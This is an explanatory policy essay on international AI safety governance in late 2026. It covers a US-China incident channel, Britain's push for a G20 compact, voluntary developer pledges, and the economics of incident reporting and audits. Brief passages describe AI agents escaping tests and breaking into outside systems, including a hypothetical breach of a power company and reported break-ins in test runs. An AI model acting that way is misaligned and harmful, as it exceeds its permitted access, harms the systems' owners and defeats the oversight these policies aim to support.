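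President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were due to meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Axios reported that after the two leaders' September summit, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited Reuters reports that the channel was not yet working and the two sides still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the two governments would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced models. Other talks were to cover misuse.

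It is unclear whether the leaders settled any of this. Beijing had also announced a three-way meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin.

A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even if the United States and China don't trust each other. Suppose an American developer's AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, and a quick call could stop them from retaliating. But they would believe the call only if the United States had already admitted some smaller incidents, so the two governments need to use the channel regularly. Shared testing methods are harder to agree on, because a good test of hacking ability also shows a rival which skills matter most to the people who wrote it.

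### Britain puts a G20 agreement before its own law

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that common international principles should come before further national legislation on AI. In 2027 Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November.

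10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails he has in mind:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham worried most that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement. He asked UK AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

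There is a good case for starting abroad, because most frontier developers are American and a British law can't easily control what they do in California. An agreement that included the United States and China would also fill the largest gap in the Paris call. But the G20's members have very different interests, as the Wassenaar Arrangement's members did, and a text they would all sign may not require much of anyone.

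Britain may also not have time to wait, as Burnham's own argument suggests. At the rates METR and UK AISI have measured, models could by November 2027 complete tasks about three to eight times as long as a year earlier. If Britain then took 24 months to draft, pass and begin enforcing a law, the law would take effect in late 2029. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce some safeguards before the summit.

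In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had argued against waiting and called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties matched to each system's risks, stronger independent oversight and more openness. The government replied on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. That is a fair answer for many everyday uses, since data protection law already applies to a hospital that misuses patient records, and equality law to a biased hiring tool. It is less clear which existing regulator would check whether a developer has properly closed the network on which it tests hacking agents. Burnham himself said that the cyber security bill before Parliament would not fully deal with AI.

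The committee has the better argument on reporting. Britain doesn't need China's agreement to require a company that sells models in Britain to tell British victims about a break-in. The EU passed its AI Act without waiting for a global deal. Limits on developing the most advanced models are different, since a country that imposed them alone might mostly drive the work elsewhere.

### Can voluntary texts work without regulators?

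Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to anything in the Paris call, but he told Global News that "it will never work" without regulators to follow up, because similar promises had failed before. According to Stanciuc, the French safety group CeSIA said the call cannot be enforced. Stanciuc also noted that it lacks shared risk limits. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* doubted how much the call could achieve without the American and Chinese governments.

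Supporters can reply that regulators need shared methods before they can enforce shared limits, if governments adopt any. Until governments agree on what an incident is and how to test a model, a binding rule could mean something different in each country. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchanges on assessing risks, while stressing that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

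This works for testing methods, because sharing them has little downside and every institute benefits when someone finds a mistake. But a company that reports an incident bears most of the harm from reporting it. Suppose ten developers agree to warn each other about incidents. Each warning is worth 1 to every developer, including the sender, but the sender also loses 3 through embarrassment and lost sales. The group gains 7 overall, but the sender ends up 2 worse off and so has a reason to keep quiet.

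Now suppose a regulator fines developers that conceal incidents. If it discovers a concealed incident with probability *q* and the fine is *F*, a developer does better by reporting when

*qF* > 2.

If the regulator catches one case in ten, the fine has to exceed 20. A voluntary agreement has no fine, so it works only when the sender gains more than it loses by reporting, for example because customers reward honesty or the victim is likely to find out anyway.

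Companies do sometimes report voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its three break-ins. But the example suggests that companies are least likely to report serious incidents, which are the most damaging to admit. So the supporters may be right that reporting should come before limits on models, and Martin-Bariteau may also be right that reporting needs a regulator. Canada's government had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the signatories, so it would have to oversee a company it supports financially.

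In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia made further voluntary promises by signing the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles had called in Scotland two months earlier. The ten principles commit developers to keep humans in control and to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It was unclear whether they are binding. Google signed the principles but not the Paris call, which asks for more specific measures, such as outside evaluation and a means of shutdown.

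In the same week, the White House set dates for the promises that American developers had made in September. The developers were to have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and compliance committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses a deadline. The dates still make these promises easier to check than anything in the Paris call, because in February anyone can ask whether a company has its committee.

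It also matters whether outsiders can tell if a developer has broken a binding rule. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the development and release of frontier models can be limited in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. For example, auditors could use network logs to check a ban on letting agents reach the internet during a hacking test, but they could check a duty to "keep humans in control" only if someone first defined what counts as a breach.

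An audit can fail even when the rule is clear. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. An auditor who picked 100 of those runs at random would have had about a 0.4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have needed to examine about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. Auditors would therefore need software that searches every log and the power to demand the logs. Companies could grant access voluntarily, but a company with something to hide could withdraw it.
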